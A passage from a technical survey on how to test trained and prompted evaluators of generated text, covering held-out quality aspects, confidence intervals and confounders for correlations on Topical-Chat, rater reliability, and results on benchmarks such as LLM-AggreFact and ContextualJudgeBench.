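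Sentence embeddings, the vectors that X-Eval uses to choose its hints, are better at recognising synonyms. Liu and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the vectors u and v of two definitions, u·v/(|u||v|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The same calculation could measure how new a held-out aspect is.

However, the embedding can only be as good as the definition. X-Eval counts understandability twice among its unseen aspects, for whole conversations and for single replies, but lists only one definition, which describes how well a system interprets what the *user* says. The hint sentence for understandability is about whether the reader can understand the *response*. For single replies, an embedding of the listed definition would therefore give the distance to the wrong quality. Many of X-Eval's definitions also open with stock phrases such as "refers to the degree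 to which", which probably makes them look more alike than they are. Any embedding is also likely to place "uses the fact" and "is supported by the fact" close together, although they mean different things.

Another approach is to correlate the human ratings for two aspects over the same texts, without using the aspects' definitions. These ratings reflect what people actually judged, but a halo effect can make two distinct qualities look like one, and the correlation also depends on the mix of texts.

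The octopus replies illustrate the problem with the mix. Over the original four, faithfulness and use of the fact had a correlation of zero. Adding four replies that state the fact correctly, and four that get it wrong and score 0 on both aspects, gives ten of the twelve replies matching scores and raises the correlation to 0.67, even though the two definitions have not changed. A truly new aspect also has no ratings until someone pays for them.

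All three measures have the same value in both directions, but what an evaluator learns may transfer better one way than the other. When Zhong and colleagues tested single-aspect versions of UniEval, the engagingness version reached 84% of the groundedness version's correlation on groundedness, but the groundedness version reached only 53% of the engagingness version's correlation on engagingness. This may be because stating a fact is only one of many things that can make a reply engaging. Training on one aspect and testing on another is probably the most direct measure of nearness, but it requires a separate model for every trained aspect.

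### Withholding whole groups

No single measure is good enough to decide which aspects count as new. A workable procedure is to use the available measures to find candidates, then have people group the aspects by meaning before anyone sees the results. Two aspects belong together if the same change to a text would make it better or worse on both. For example, an invented date lowers consistency, accuracy, faithfulness and factuality, so these form one group. Since annotators in earlier surveys often disagreed about what a criterion meant, at least two people should group the aspects independently and publish their groupings.

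The developer then removes a whole group of aspects from training, in every task. For OpeNLGauge, withholding the support group would mean removing the seven aspects about support and correctness from summarisation, data-to-text and question answering. QAGS, which Kartáč and colleagues already use, has the ratings needed for this test. It would suit the test better than Topical-Chat because its raters did judge support.

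Definitions that mix several qualities need care. To withhold use of a supplied fact, for example, a developer would have to remove coverage and informativeness and deal with the overlap with engagingness. Hong and colleagues' tree of aspects for UFEval would be a good starting point for grouping, although they split their data by sub-task, not by branch.

Holding out a whole group of related aspects is a harsher test than most users need, because the aspect they want to evaluate will often be similar to one in the training data. Reporting results by how far each held-out aspect is from the training aspects lets users find the case most like their own.

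| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the name | Accuracy of summaries, after training on their consistency |
| The kind of text | Naturalness in data-to-text, after training on naturalness in dialogue |
| A neighbouring quality | Representation in keywords, after training on coverage in summaries |
| The quality itself | Inquisitiveness, after training on nothing about asking questions |

OpeNLGauge's groundedness test belongs in the second row if groundedness means support, and in the third if it means using the fact. Almost all of UFEval's held-out text aspects belong in the second or third row, so its average gives little information about the fourth row.

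Every row should include the untrained backbone's score so readers can see how much evaluator training added. Without the backbone's 0.436 on groundedness, a reader could credit all of X-Eval's 0.728 to that training. A second model, trained with the held-out group included, would show how much the evaluator lost by not having seen it.

Training the extra models need not take much labelling or compute. For OpeNLGauge, the labels already exist, and training five models, each with a different group left out, would take about thirty hours on one graphics card. The developer can still release the model trained on all the groups.

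## What a correlation on a small rated dataset can show

OpeNLGauge's Pearson correlation of 0.485 on groundedness, its held-out aspect, comes from 360 replies in 60 conversations, so its margin of error is wide. More replies would narrow the margin, but an evaluator could still reach about 0.48 without judging groundedness at all.

### A confidence interval for 0.485

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of samples. For correlations the usual procedure is Fisher's transformation, which turns r into a number with a roughly normal distribution:

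z = arctanh(r) = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of independent observations. For r = 0.485 and n = 360, z is 0.530 and its standard error is 0.053. The 95% interval for z (1.96 standard errors either way) is 0.426 to 0.633. Converting back with tanh gives an interval for r of 0.40 to 0.56.

This calculation treats the 360 replies as independent, but they come in groups of six that share a conversation and a fact. An evaluator that misinterprets one fact may misjudge all six replies. If replies in the same group carried no independent information, there would be only 60 observations, and the interval would be 0.26 to 0.66. That range runs from well below the untrained backbone's correlation (0.374) almost to the ensemble's (0.704).

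The right answer probably lies between these extremes. A common approximation for the effective number of observations is n/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], where k is the number of replies per context and ρ is how alike replies to the same context are. If ρ were 0.2, the 360 replies would count as 180 independent observations, and the interval would be 0.36 to 0.59.

The sample size, n, is not always clear. Mehri and Eskenazi left out the 60 original human replies when they tested metrics on these ratings, to be fair to metrics that use those replies as reference answers. Gao and colleagues also list five systems for this dataset instead of six. With 300 independent replies, the interval would be 0.39 to 0.57.

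### Resampling contexts and systems

Fisher's method also assumes normally distributed scores, and ratings with only four possible values don't fit that assumption. Bootstrapping avoids it by repeatedly sampling a new dataset from the original at random, with replacement, and recomputing the correlation. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these correlations form the 95% confidence interval.

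Resampling should draw whole conversations, because drawing replies one at a time would treat replies from the same conversation as independent. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) similarly resamples whole voice-assistant sessions and keeps the scores for all eight rated qualities together.

Resampling conversations shows how much the result might change with new conversations but the same sources of replies. A user who wants to evaluate a new chatbot also needs to know how much it might change with new sources. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compared resampling methods on three sets of rated summaries. They split both the systems and the input documents in half, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation from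 the other. They repeated this 1,000 times per method. The table shows how often the interval contained that correlation, as a range over the three datasets.

| Method | Correlations within each input, averaged | System-level correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 100% | 72–87% |
| Resample inputs | 62–73% | 58–70% |
| Resample systems | 72–73% | 76–81% |
| Resample both | 88–93% | 82–98% |

Deutsch, Dror and Roth expected a 95% interval from one half of the data to contain the other half's correlation 95% of the time. That seems too strict, because the other half's correlation has its own sampling error. With two similar halves, a correct 95% interval would contain it only about 83% of the time. Resampling inputs alone still falls well short of 83%, while resampling both inputs and systems roughly meets or exceeds it.

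The resulting intervals can be very wide. On one dataset of news summaries, the interval for the system-level Kendall correlation of ROUGE-2, a word-overlap metric, ran from −0.09 to 0.84.

Topical-Chat is a poor dataset for resampling systems because it has only six sources of replies, of which two are human and four are the same model. About 9% of resamples, (4/6)⁶, would contain no human replies. One can still compute an interval, but we can learn very little from these six sources about how the evaluator would do on a chatbot from 2026.

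### Comparing two evaluators on the same ratings

Checking whether two evaluators' intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them. Both evaluators face the same replies and the same human ratings, so a run of odd ratings tends to lower both correlations together. Williams' test allows for this. Let r₁ and r₂ be the evaluators' correlations with people, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. Then

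t = (r₁ − r₂)√[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³/4]

where K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. A t above about 2 is significant at the usual 5% level.

The results tables from Kartáč and colleagues give each evaluator's correlation with people but not r₁₂. Suppose it is 0.5 in both of these comparisons:

| Comparison on groundedness | Difference | t if n = 360 | t if n = 60 |
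|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model over backbone | 0.111 | 2.41 | 0.96 |
| Ensemble over fine-tuned model | 0.219 | 5.79 | 2.32 |

The evidence that the fine-tuned model falls short of its teachers on groundedness is stronger than the evidence that it improves on the backbone, because only the shortfall still holds with the pessimistic count of 60.

Williams' test also has weaknesses. It assumes normally distributed scores, and Deutsch, Dror and Roth found that it can miss real differences. They compared ROUGE-1 with damaged versions that used only a random share of each summary's words, and the test almost never detected that the intact version was better. They attribute this to the modest correlations in summarisation. In a set of translation metrics with correlations averaging 0.9, the test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs, but only 3 after they lowered the average to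 0.6.

They recommend a permutation test instead. After putting both evaluators' scores on the same scale, the researcher randomly swaps scores between the two evaluators, recomputes the difference in correlation, and repeats. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. For Topical-Chat, swapping all the scores for a conversation together would be sensible.

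A claim about generalisation often requires testing a difference between gains, for example to show that OpeNLGauge gained less on groundedness than on the trained aspects. Williams' test doesn't cover this, but a bootstrap does if each resampled conversation keeps its ratings for all four aspects and its scores from both models.

### How overall quality can pass for groundedness

Suppose an evaluator ignores the aspect in its prompt and scores how good a reply is overall. Suppose also that its scores correlate 0.8 with overall quality, and that overall quality correlates 0.6 with groundedness because better replies tend to use the fact. If quality is the only link between the evaluator's scores and groundedness, the scores correlate 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with groundedness.

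That is within 0.005 of OpeNLGauge's result. The 0.8 and 0.6 are invented, but the published averages for Topical-Chat allow a rough check with real data. Human-written replies average 0.84 on groundedness, and machine-written replies average 0.40. A rule could ignore the fact and score every human-written reply 1 and every machine-written reply 0. A third of the replies are human-written, so the covariance between the rule's scores and the ratings is ⅓ × ⅔ × 0.44 = 0.0978. The standard deviation of the rule's scores is 0.471, and that of the averaged ratings should be about 0.447, given how often the raters agreed. The correlation is therefore 0.0978/(0.471 × 0.447), or about 0.46.

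This does not prove that OpeNLGauge works this way. TIGERScore, a real evaluator of general quality, did far worse than the imaginary rule on groundedness, with a correlation of 0.137. But a correlation of 0.485 is not enough on its own to rule out the explanation.

Partial correlation can help. It measures how far the evaluator's scores m and the groundedness ratings g still agree once we remove what overall quality q predicts in each:

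r(m,g | q) = [r(m,g) − r(m,q) r(g,q)] / √{[1 − r(m,q)²][1 − r(g,q)²]}

With the invented figures, the partial correlation is (0.485 − 0.48)/(0.6 × 0.8), or 0.01, so almost none of the correlation remains after controlling for overall quality. If the evaluator correlated only 0.4 with overall quality, the partial correlation would be 0.33, and the 0.485 would be decent evidence that it judges groundedness. The ensemble's correlation of 0.704 would give a partial correlation of 0.47 even if the ensemble correlated 0.8 with overall quality.

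Anyone with the evaluator's scores could run this check, since the Topical-Chat ratings include overall quality. Two complications affect the result in opposite directions.

The overall quality rating partly reflects groundedness. Mehri and Eskenazi asked raters for an overall impression "given your answers above", and the five specific ratings together predicted it with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. Raters weighted the aspects differently, and one rater gave particular weight to the use of knowledge. Controlling for overall quality therefore removes part of the effect that the test is meant to detect. Controlling for the four aspects other than use of knowledge would be better.

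Noise in the quality ratings has the opposite effect. If 20% of the variance in those ratings is random error, then for the evaluator that judges only quality, the two correlations with measured quality fall to about 0.72 and 0.54, and the partial correlation is 0.16 instead of zero. A small positive partial correlation is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator judges anything beyond quality.

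The same formula works for other possible confounders. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) applies it to prompted judges, controlling for response length, which is easy to measure without error, and bootstraps the difference between the raw and controlled correlations.

### Testing whether aspects are distinct

Psychologists have faced this problem for decades, because a test meant to measure one ability can easily measure another. Their usual tool is the multitrait-multimethod table, which shows the correlations between several qualities, each measured in several ways. Two measures of the same quality should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and measures of different qualities should correlate much less, even when they come from the same person or model (divergent validity).

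*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied this to SummEval, where three experts rated summaries from 17 models on four aspects. Some of the Kendall correlations from its table are below.

| Ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Coherence, different experts | 0.69–0.81 |
| Relevance, different experts | 0.72–0.79 |
| Fluency, different experts | 0.40–0.63 |
| Coherence and relevance, same expert | 0.65–0.71 |
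| Fluency and relevance, same expert | 0.41–0.65 |
| Coherence and consistency, same expert | 0.09–0.41 |

Xiao and colleagues point to coherence and relevance, which the experts' ratings barely distinguish. Two experts' coherence ratings matched each other only slightly better than one expert's coherence ratings matched the same expert's relevance ratings. Fluency looks at least as hard to distinguish from relevance, because an expert's fluency ratings matched the same expert's relevance ratings about as well as they matched another expert's fluency ratings. Factor analysis, a method for finding a smaller number of hidden qualities behind the ratings, did support four separate factors, but some were highly correlated.

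They also tested G-Eval, a prompted judge. The version that asked GPT-4 about coherence correlated 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but 0.75 with their ratings of both fluency and relevance. These figures are uncertain, because a Kendall correlation of 0.65 over 17 models has an interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.81. Still, a score that tracks all three qualities equally well does little to measure coherence specifically.

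When groundedness is the held-out aspect, researchers can correlate the evaluator's groundedness scores with the human ratings for every other aspect too. If the scores correlate with coherence ratings as strongly as with groundedness ratings, the evaluator probably isn't measuring groundedness specifically. Evaluation papers usually publish only the correlation between each score and its own aspect, although computing the others requires only a few lines of code and no new ratings.

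### Rater disagreement as a limit

Even a perfect evaluator would not correlate perfectly with noisy ratings. The highest possible correlation depends on reliability, which is the share of a score's variance that reflects real differences rather than random error. Xiao and colleagues explain that the correlation between two scores cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

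If the average correlation between pairs of raters is r, the average of k raters' scores has a reliability of kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]. For three raters with a pairwise correlation of 0.71, the reliability is 2.13/2.42 = 0.88, so an evaluator with no random error of its own could reach a correlation of √0.88, or 0.94, with their average score. The table applies this calculation to the Topical-Chat ratings.

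| Aspect | Agreement between two raters | Highest attainable correlation | Fine-tuned OpeNLGauge | OpeNLGauge as a share of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.485 | 52% |
| Coherence | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.531 | 60% |
| Engagingness | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.622 | 69% |
| Naturalness | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.522 | 61% |

Disagreement between raters therefore cannot explain the weak result on groundedness. Allowing for it makes groundedness look slightly worse relative to the other aspects.

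The ensemble's correlation of 0.704 leaves room for improvement, even though the agreement between two raters is 0.71. The evaluator is compared with the average of three raters, which is less noisy than any one of them, so its correlation can exceed 0.71. Prompted GPT-4 reached 0.810 on the same ratings.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee that raters judged the quality they were asked to judge. A halo effect shared by all three would raise both their agreement and the supposed limit.

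Agreement between human raters is also an estimate. The *Reliability Assessment* of audio judges reports intervals for both human–human and judge–human correlations, and finds that they overlap on seven of eight qualities. This overlap is limited evidence that a judge is reliable. On the handling of accents and dialects, the human raters' correlation with each other was 0.08, which a judge could match by guessing. On audio clarity, where the raters agreed more (0.47), the interval for the judge's correlation with them ran only from 0.00 to 0.30.

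### Tied scores

The many ties in the groundedness ratings lower the highest Pearson correlation that an evaluator with finely graded scores can reach. If the ratings were an even split of zeros and ones and the evaluator's scores followed a bell curve, the correlation could not exceed 0.80, even if every reply rated one scored higher than every reply rated zero. An evaluator that mostly answers 0 or 100 therefore has an advantage unrelated to how well it understands the fact.

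Ties cause more trouble when researchers compute correlations within each conversation. If all six replies have the same rating, or the evaluator gives all six the same score, the correlation is undefined, and in practice researchers drop that conversation from the average. In their work on ties, Deutsch and colleagues showed that an evaluator could get a higher average correlation by producing more ties. They rounded the scores of Metric-X, a translation metric, into a small number of bins. This turned close scores into ties, so many difficult groups dropped out and the average correlation rose by a large margin. A paper that averages correlations across conversations should report how many conversations the average includes.

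Pairwise accuracy with credit for correct ties avoids the undefined cases, but it assumes that tied texts are equally good. Gao and colleagues doubt this for coarse scales, where two texts can get the same rating because the scale has too few levels to separate them. For example, two replies that both "use the fact" may use it very differently.

### Pooling or averaging within contexts

Pooling all the replies also lets an evaluator raise its correlation by predicting which conversations tend to get high ratings. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) demonstrates this in machine translation with "sentinel" metrics, which researchers built to be bad. One scores a translation from the source text alone, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score and cannot distinguish good translations from bad ones. It scored 0.000 on two segment-level measures but 0.262 on another, ahead of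 about half of the metrics compared.

This is compatible with the stable rankings that Gao and colleagues got from pooled Pearson correlation, because a stable ranking can still partly reflect the wrong skill.

On Topical-Chat, pooling could raise an evaluator's correlation if it detects that eight conversations have no fact attached. Computing the correlation within each conversation and then averaging removes this advantage, but an evaluator could still gain from recognising human writing, because every conversation has both human and machine replies. Averaging correlations computed within each of the six sources removes that second advantage. The rule that reached 0.46 gives every reply from a source the same score, so it would have no correlation within any source. A developer who claims that an evaluator judges groundedness should report the within-source average beside the pooled correlation.

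### Very bad systems in the sample

A few very bad systems can make an evaluator's correlation with human ratings misleadingly high. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes translation metrics whose system-level correlations with human ratings reached 0.9 over a large group of systems but fell sharply among the best ones. Among the top four, some correlations were negative. Pearson correlation is especially sensitive to this because a single outlier can dominate it. In one example from Deutsch and colleagues, adding one extreme point raised Pearson to 0.99, while Kendall was 0.82.

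The choice of systems also affects how much each aspect of quality influences the correlation. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) splits human translation scores into adequacy (whether the meaning survives) and fluency. Averaged over five datasets, adequacy varied three times as much between systems as fluency did (0.36 against 0.12), so the overall human ranking of systems mostly followed adequacy, as did the ranking of metrics. In 26–33% of system pairs, the system with better adequacy had worse fluency.

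Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, turn this balance into a setting:

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

The averages above give β = 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. The researcher picks a target value, and an algorithm finds system weights that reach it while staying as equal as possible. The earlier paper changed the balance by creating artificial systems, but Shayegh and Kazemi criticise these as unrepresentative. Their weighting method uses only real systems, though it reduces the effective sample size. If the weights w add up to 1, the effective number of systems is 1/Σw².

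Reweighting would not help much with Topical-Chat, because the dataset has no replies of intermediate clarity, between the often garbled machine replies and the clear human ones, to weight more heavily. A proper test of groundedness would need fluent replies from several competent chatbots, with some replies using the fact and others not.

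## Trained judges tried on other test sets

Developers mostly test an evaluator on datasets they chose themselves. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) ran each of four published evaluators on the test sets that the other three teams had built. All four date from 2023 and judge answers to general instructions.

| Evaluator | Backbone | Training labels from | What it returns | Test labels from |
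|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | Vicuna | GPT-4 | Scores for two answers side by side | GPT-4 |
| PandaLM | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | The better of two answers | People |
| Auto-J | LLaMA 2 | People | The better of two answers, or a score for one | People |
| Prometheus | LLaMA 2 | GPT-4 | A score for one answer | GPT-4 |

In the results below, the first three columns give the percentage of pairs judged correctly, and the last gives Pearson correlation.

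| Evaluator | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus, scoring each answer separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | n/a |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 79.2 | 76.0 | 57.0 | 0.734 |

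Huang and colleagues conclude that an evaluator's performance drops sharply on a format it was not trained on. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare pairs of answers, and reached only about 0.4 when scoring single answers. Prometheus was trained to score single answers, and did worse than guessing when choosing between two. Having Prometheus score the two answers separately and then comparing the scores more than doubled its accuracy on JudgeLM's test, so most of its original failure was due to the format.

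Scores drop much less between tests that share a format. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM's score.

The results for Prometheus also show that a developer's own out-of-domain test may reveal little about how well an evaluator generalises. Prometheus scored about the same on the out-of-domain part of its own test set (0.869) as on the in-domain part (0.864). But on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that none of the four evaluators' developers built, it was right 53% of the time, against 67% for GPT-4. The other three evaluators scored between 49% and 55%.

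### Hallucination and other aspects

Huang and colleagues tested the judges on specific quality aspects using HaluEval, which contains hallucinations in answers, summaries and dialogue. Auto-J and the seven-billion-parameter version of Prometheus each judged the texts twice, once with a prompt adapted to hallucination and once with their original prompt. The figures are percentages of correct judgements.

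| Evaluator | Answers | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, adapted prompt | 58.3 | 53.1 | 63.1 |
| Auto-J, original prompt | 59.6 | 53.5 | 64.5 |
| Prometheus, adapted prompt | 47.9 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| Prometheus, original prompt | 48.9 | 46.6 | 53.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.5 | 62.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 84.5 |

Telling the two evaluators to look for hallucinations made them slightly worse in all six comparisons. Huang and colleagues infer that both had lost the general ability to follow instructions. This is more surprising for Prometheus, because its developers trained it on thousands of criteria.

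SALAD-Bench, a safety test, may be an exception. The adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy on it from 71.8% to 86.9%. But an earlier, longer version of the same paper (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) also gives 72.8% for what seems to be the same setting, so the improvement may come from a misprint.

The failure to follow instructions was more visible in JudgeLM and PandaLM, which kept to their usual format and gave no explanation when the prompt required one before the verdict. Huang and colleagues write that general models, by contrast, improve by a large margin with better prompting. On PandaLM's test, GPT-3.5 did improve from 64.4% to 70.0% when it explained itself first, but GPT-4 fell from 75.8% to 64.9% when the prompt included worked examples.

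The evaluators also did badly on LLMBar, where each adversarial pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one that looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. All four evaluators scored below 50% on each of the four adversarial sets, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. An evaluator with this weakness would struggle to judge groundedness, since unsupported claims are usually written fluently.

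### Why Huang and colleagues call them classifiers

Huang and colleagues then trained three types of model of their own on each of the four training sets. The first was Vicuna, which generated its verdict as text, as usual. The second was Vicuna with a classification head, a small new output layer that returns a label or number directly. The third was DeBERTa, also with a classification head. DeBERTa is about twenty times smaller than Vicuna and processes text but doesn't generate it.

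| Model | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing its verdict | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, classification head | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, classification head | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.835 |

The ability to write text barely improved the models' judging. DeBERTa did clearly worse only on Auto-J's test, probably because many of those texts exceed its limit of 512 tokens (word pieces). The three models' scores were also much closer to each other than to GPT-4's. On Prometheus's test, they correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another and at about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

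From this, Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier" that has overfitted its training data. The results show that a model can score highly on a developer's own test without general language ability. DeBERTa reached 0.813 even on the out-of-domain part of Prometheus's test. The results are weaker evidence about what happens inside the larger evaluators, because three models trained on the same labels will learn the same quirks and agree with each other whether or not the largest can still do other things.

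Training a JudgeLM-style evaluator to give explanations with its scores barely changed its accuracy on JudgeLM's own test (82.7% without explanations, 82.3% with them). On SALAD-Bench, however, the same change lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 75.2%.

The failures also seem to be concentrated in unfamiliar cases. To estimate whether a case resembled an evaluator's training, Huang and colleagues, in the 2024 version, measured how concentrated the evaluator's word probabilities were compared with those of its backbone. On the half of SALAD-Bench where JudgeLM was most confident by this measure, it was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 82.5% on a random half. Sending the less confident half to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average over four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4's 78.9%.

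These results cover four trained evaluators from 2023, all with early LLaMA-family backbones. The 2025 version added newer prompted judges, such as DeepSeek-V3, but no newer trained evaluators. The four were also trained on only one or two fixed formats, so the findings may apply less to X-Eval, which was trained on four formats, and OpeNLGauge, which was trained on almost forty aspects.

### LLM-AggreFact

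*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small evaluator and LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that tests whether evaluators can tell if a supplied document supports an answer. None of the four home tests covers this. The benchmark combines ten existing datasets and has about 13,000 test claims. The documents include news articles, interviews, council meetings, Wikipedia passages and web pages that a system retrieved to answer a question. Language models wrote the claims, except for one set of sentences from Wikipedia.

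Human annotators labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by its documents. Some of the datasets also had a label for partial support, which LLM-AggreFact counts as unsupported. The octopus reply that states the fact and adds a claim about blue blood would therefore get that label. MiniCheck's developers left out HaluEval because its errors were written by a language model on instruction, and they wanted errors that models make without being told to.

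The measure is balanced accuracy:

BAcc = ½ × [TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)]

The score is the average of the share of supported claims that the evaluator accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. An evaluator that accepts every claim therefore gets 50%, even on the CNN news summaries, where 90% of the claims are supported.

MiniCheck is a fine-tuned Flan-T5-large, the same base model that X-Eval uses. It was trained on 21,000 existing inference examples and 14,000 new ones made with GPT-4. Half of the new examples start from a claim, such as that a stadium holds 3,000 people. GPT-4 writes a document that supports the claim only if the reader combines two sentences, such as one giving the old capacity as 1,500 and another reporting that a renovation doubled it. GPT-4 then writes a second document that leaves out one of those sentences and so no longer supports the claim.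 The other half start from real news articles, from which the developers deleted sentences one at a time.

Here is the average balanced accuracy over the ten datasets. The cut-off between supported and unsupported is either fixed at the middle of the scale or tuned on each dataset's validation examples.

| Evaluator | Fixed cut-off | Tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 75.3 | n/a |
| MiniCheck | 74.7 | 75.1 |
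| Claude 3 Opus, prompted | 74.1 | n/a |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 69.6 | n/a |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1 | 71.3 |
| MiniCheck without the new examples | 59.9 | 69.1 |

A model with 770 million parameters nearly matched GPT-4 and cost $0.24 for the whole test set, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Fine-tuning did much better here than anywhere in Huang and colleagues' comparison, though the task was much narrower.

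The new examples seem to add 14.8 points with the fixed cut-off, but 6.0 with tuned cut-offs. So more than half of the apparent gain came from moving scores to the correct side of the fixed cut-off, and the rest came from ranking claims better.

### Later scores on LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* later added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, and ranked Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B first. Bespoke Labs, which made the model, reports a score of 77.4% for it and 71.8% for HHEM 2.1, a similar evaluator from Vectara. By November 2026, *GauntletScore* (2026) had reached 79.5%, which, according to its title, matches the best published checkers.

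On the original ten datasets, GauntletScore averages 78.7%, only 3.4 points above GPT-4's result in 2024. That is slow progress given how much language models improved over the same period.

The labels may be part of the explanation. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions from specialists in 32 fields, GPT-4 scored 59.2% and GauntletScore scored 60.0%. When years of better models barely move a score, the labels seem likely to be noisy or to depend on information the evaluators never receive. *DeepFact* (2026), which covers claims in long research reports, offers some support for this. It found that experts were unreliable when they labelled a claim once but did better as auditors revising disputed labels, eventually reaching 90.9% accuracy.

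Small differences between the top scores also mean little. GauntletScore combines two component models, called readers, and averages about 1.7 points more than the better one, which averages 77.9% alone. Half of that gain comes from the CNN summaries, where the combination scored 9.3 points higher. In the 2024 release, the CNN test set had 558 claims, of which 10% were unsupported. Those roughly 56 claims determine half of the CNN score, so each is worth almost a full point.

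Good scores on LLM-AggreFact also don't guarantee good scores on harder material. On *DeepFact*'s research reports, the best traditional fact-checker reached an accuracy of about 58%, 24.9 points below the new system. Vectara has added a prompted judge that receives human-labelled examples of hallucinations, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* cites the limitations of existing detectors as the reason.

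### ContextualJudgeBench

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 response pairs. The judge must pick the better response in each pair by applying criteria in a fixed order. It first checks whether either response wrongly refuses to answer, or answers when it should refuse. If both give a real answer, the more faithful one wins. Completeness decides between equally faithful responses, and conciseness between equally complete ones.

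There are eight sets of about 250 response pairs, five for question answering and three for summarisation. Some labels come from earlier human annotations. For other pairs, a language model wrote or edited one response to make it worse in a chosen way, for example by adding unsupported claims.

Each judge evaluates every pair twice, with the order swapped, and the pair counts as correct only if the judge is right both times. Xu and colleagues call this measure consistent accuracy. Here are some of the results, in per cent.

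| Model | Should answer | Should refuse | Faithful answers | Faithful summaries | All eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, prompted | 96.0 | 48.4 | 84.4 | 59.2 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 92.0 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6 | 32.4 | 60.8 | 54.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 71.6 | 42.4 | 68.0 | 48.4 | 47.0 |
| SFRJudge-8B | 70.8 | 22.0 | 40.4 | 38.8 | 39.3 |
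| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 28.0 | 43.2 | 34.8 | 34.8 | 29.7 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 22.0 | 29.6 | 22.4 | 29.6 | 24.1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 93.6 | 20.4 | 83.2 | 70.4 | n/a |

The highest overall score that Xu and colleagues report is 55.3%, achieved by o1. Because o1 dates from 2024, this score doesn't show what current models can do. SFRJudge-70B, the best of the 11 evaluators, scored 4.4 points higher overall than Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size, but 7.2 points lower at recognising faithful answers.

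MiniCheck-7B's results look better than they are because it scores each response alone, so swapping the order of the responses can't change its choice. Random scores would therefore be right in both orders half the time, while a judge that guesses separately on each run would be right both times only a quarter of the time. Still, 83.2% and 70.4% are far above 50%, and a small specialised model seems well suited to finding unsupported claims.

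But when the documents did not contain the answer, MiniCheck-7B scored the refusal above the invented answer in only 20.4% of pairs. A refusal has little content for the documents to support, so it raises the same problem as the bland reply about a day at the aquarium. The smaller evaluators had a similar weakness, which Xu and colleagues suspect was caused by fine-tuning. The table fits this explanation, since SFRJudge-8B did much better than Llama 3.1 8B when an answer was possible and much worse when it wasn't.

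Models sometimes made the correct choice for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations from six models and check whether each correct choice used the right criterion. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when only the choices that passed this check counted as correct. Models mostly gave the right reasons for faithfulness and refusals, and the wrong ones for completeness and conciseness.

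Long responses were harder to judge, especially with long documents. However, the longest responses probably come mostly from the conciseness set for question answering, where the worse response averages 281 tokens and o1 scored 15.3%. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from judging conciseness rather than from length.

### How these benchmarks differ from Topical-Chat

| | Topical-Chat ratings | LLM-AggreFact | ContextualJudgeBench |
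|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 360 replies | About 13,000 claims | 2,000 pairs |
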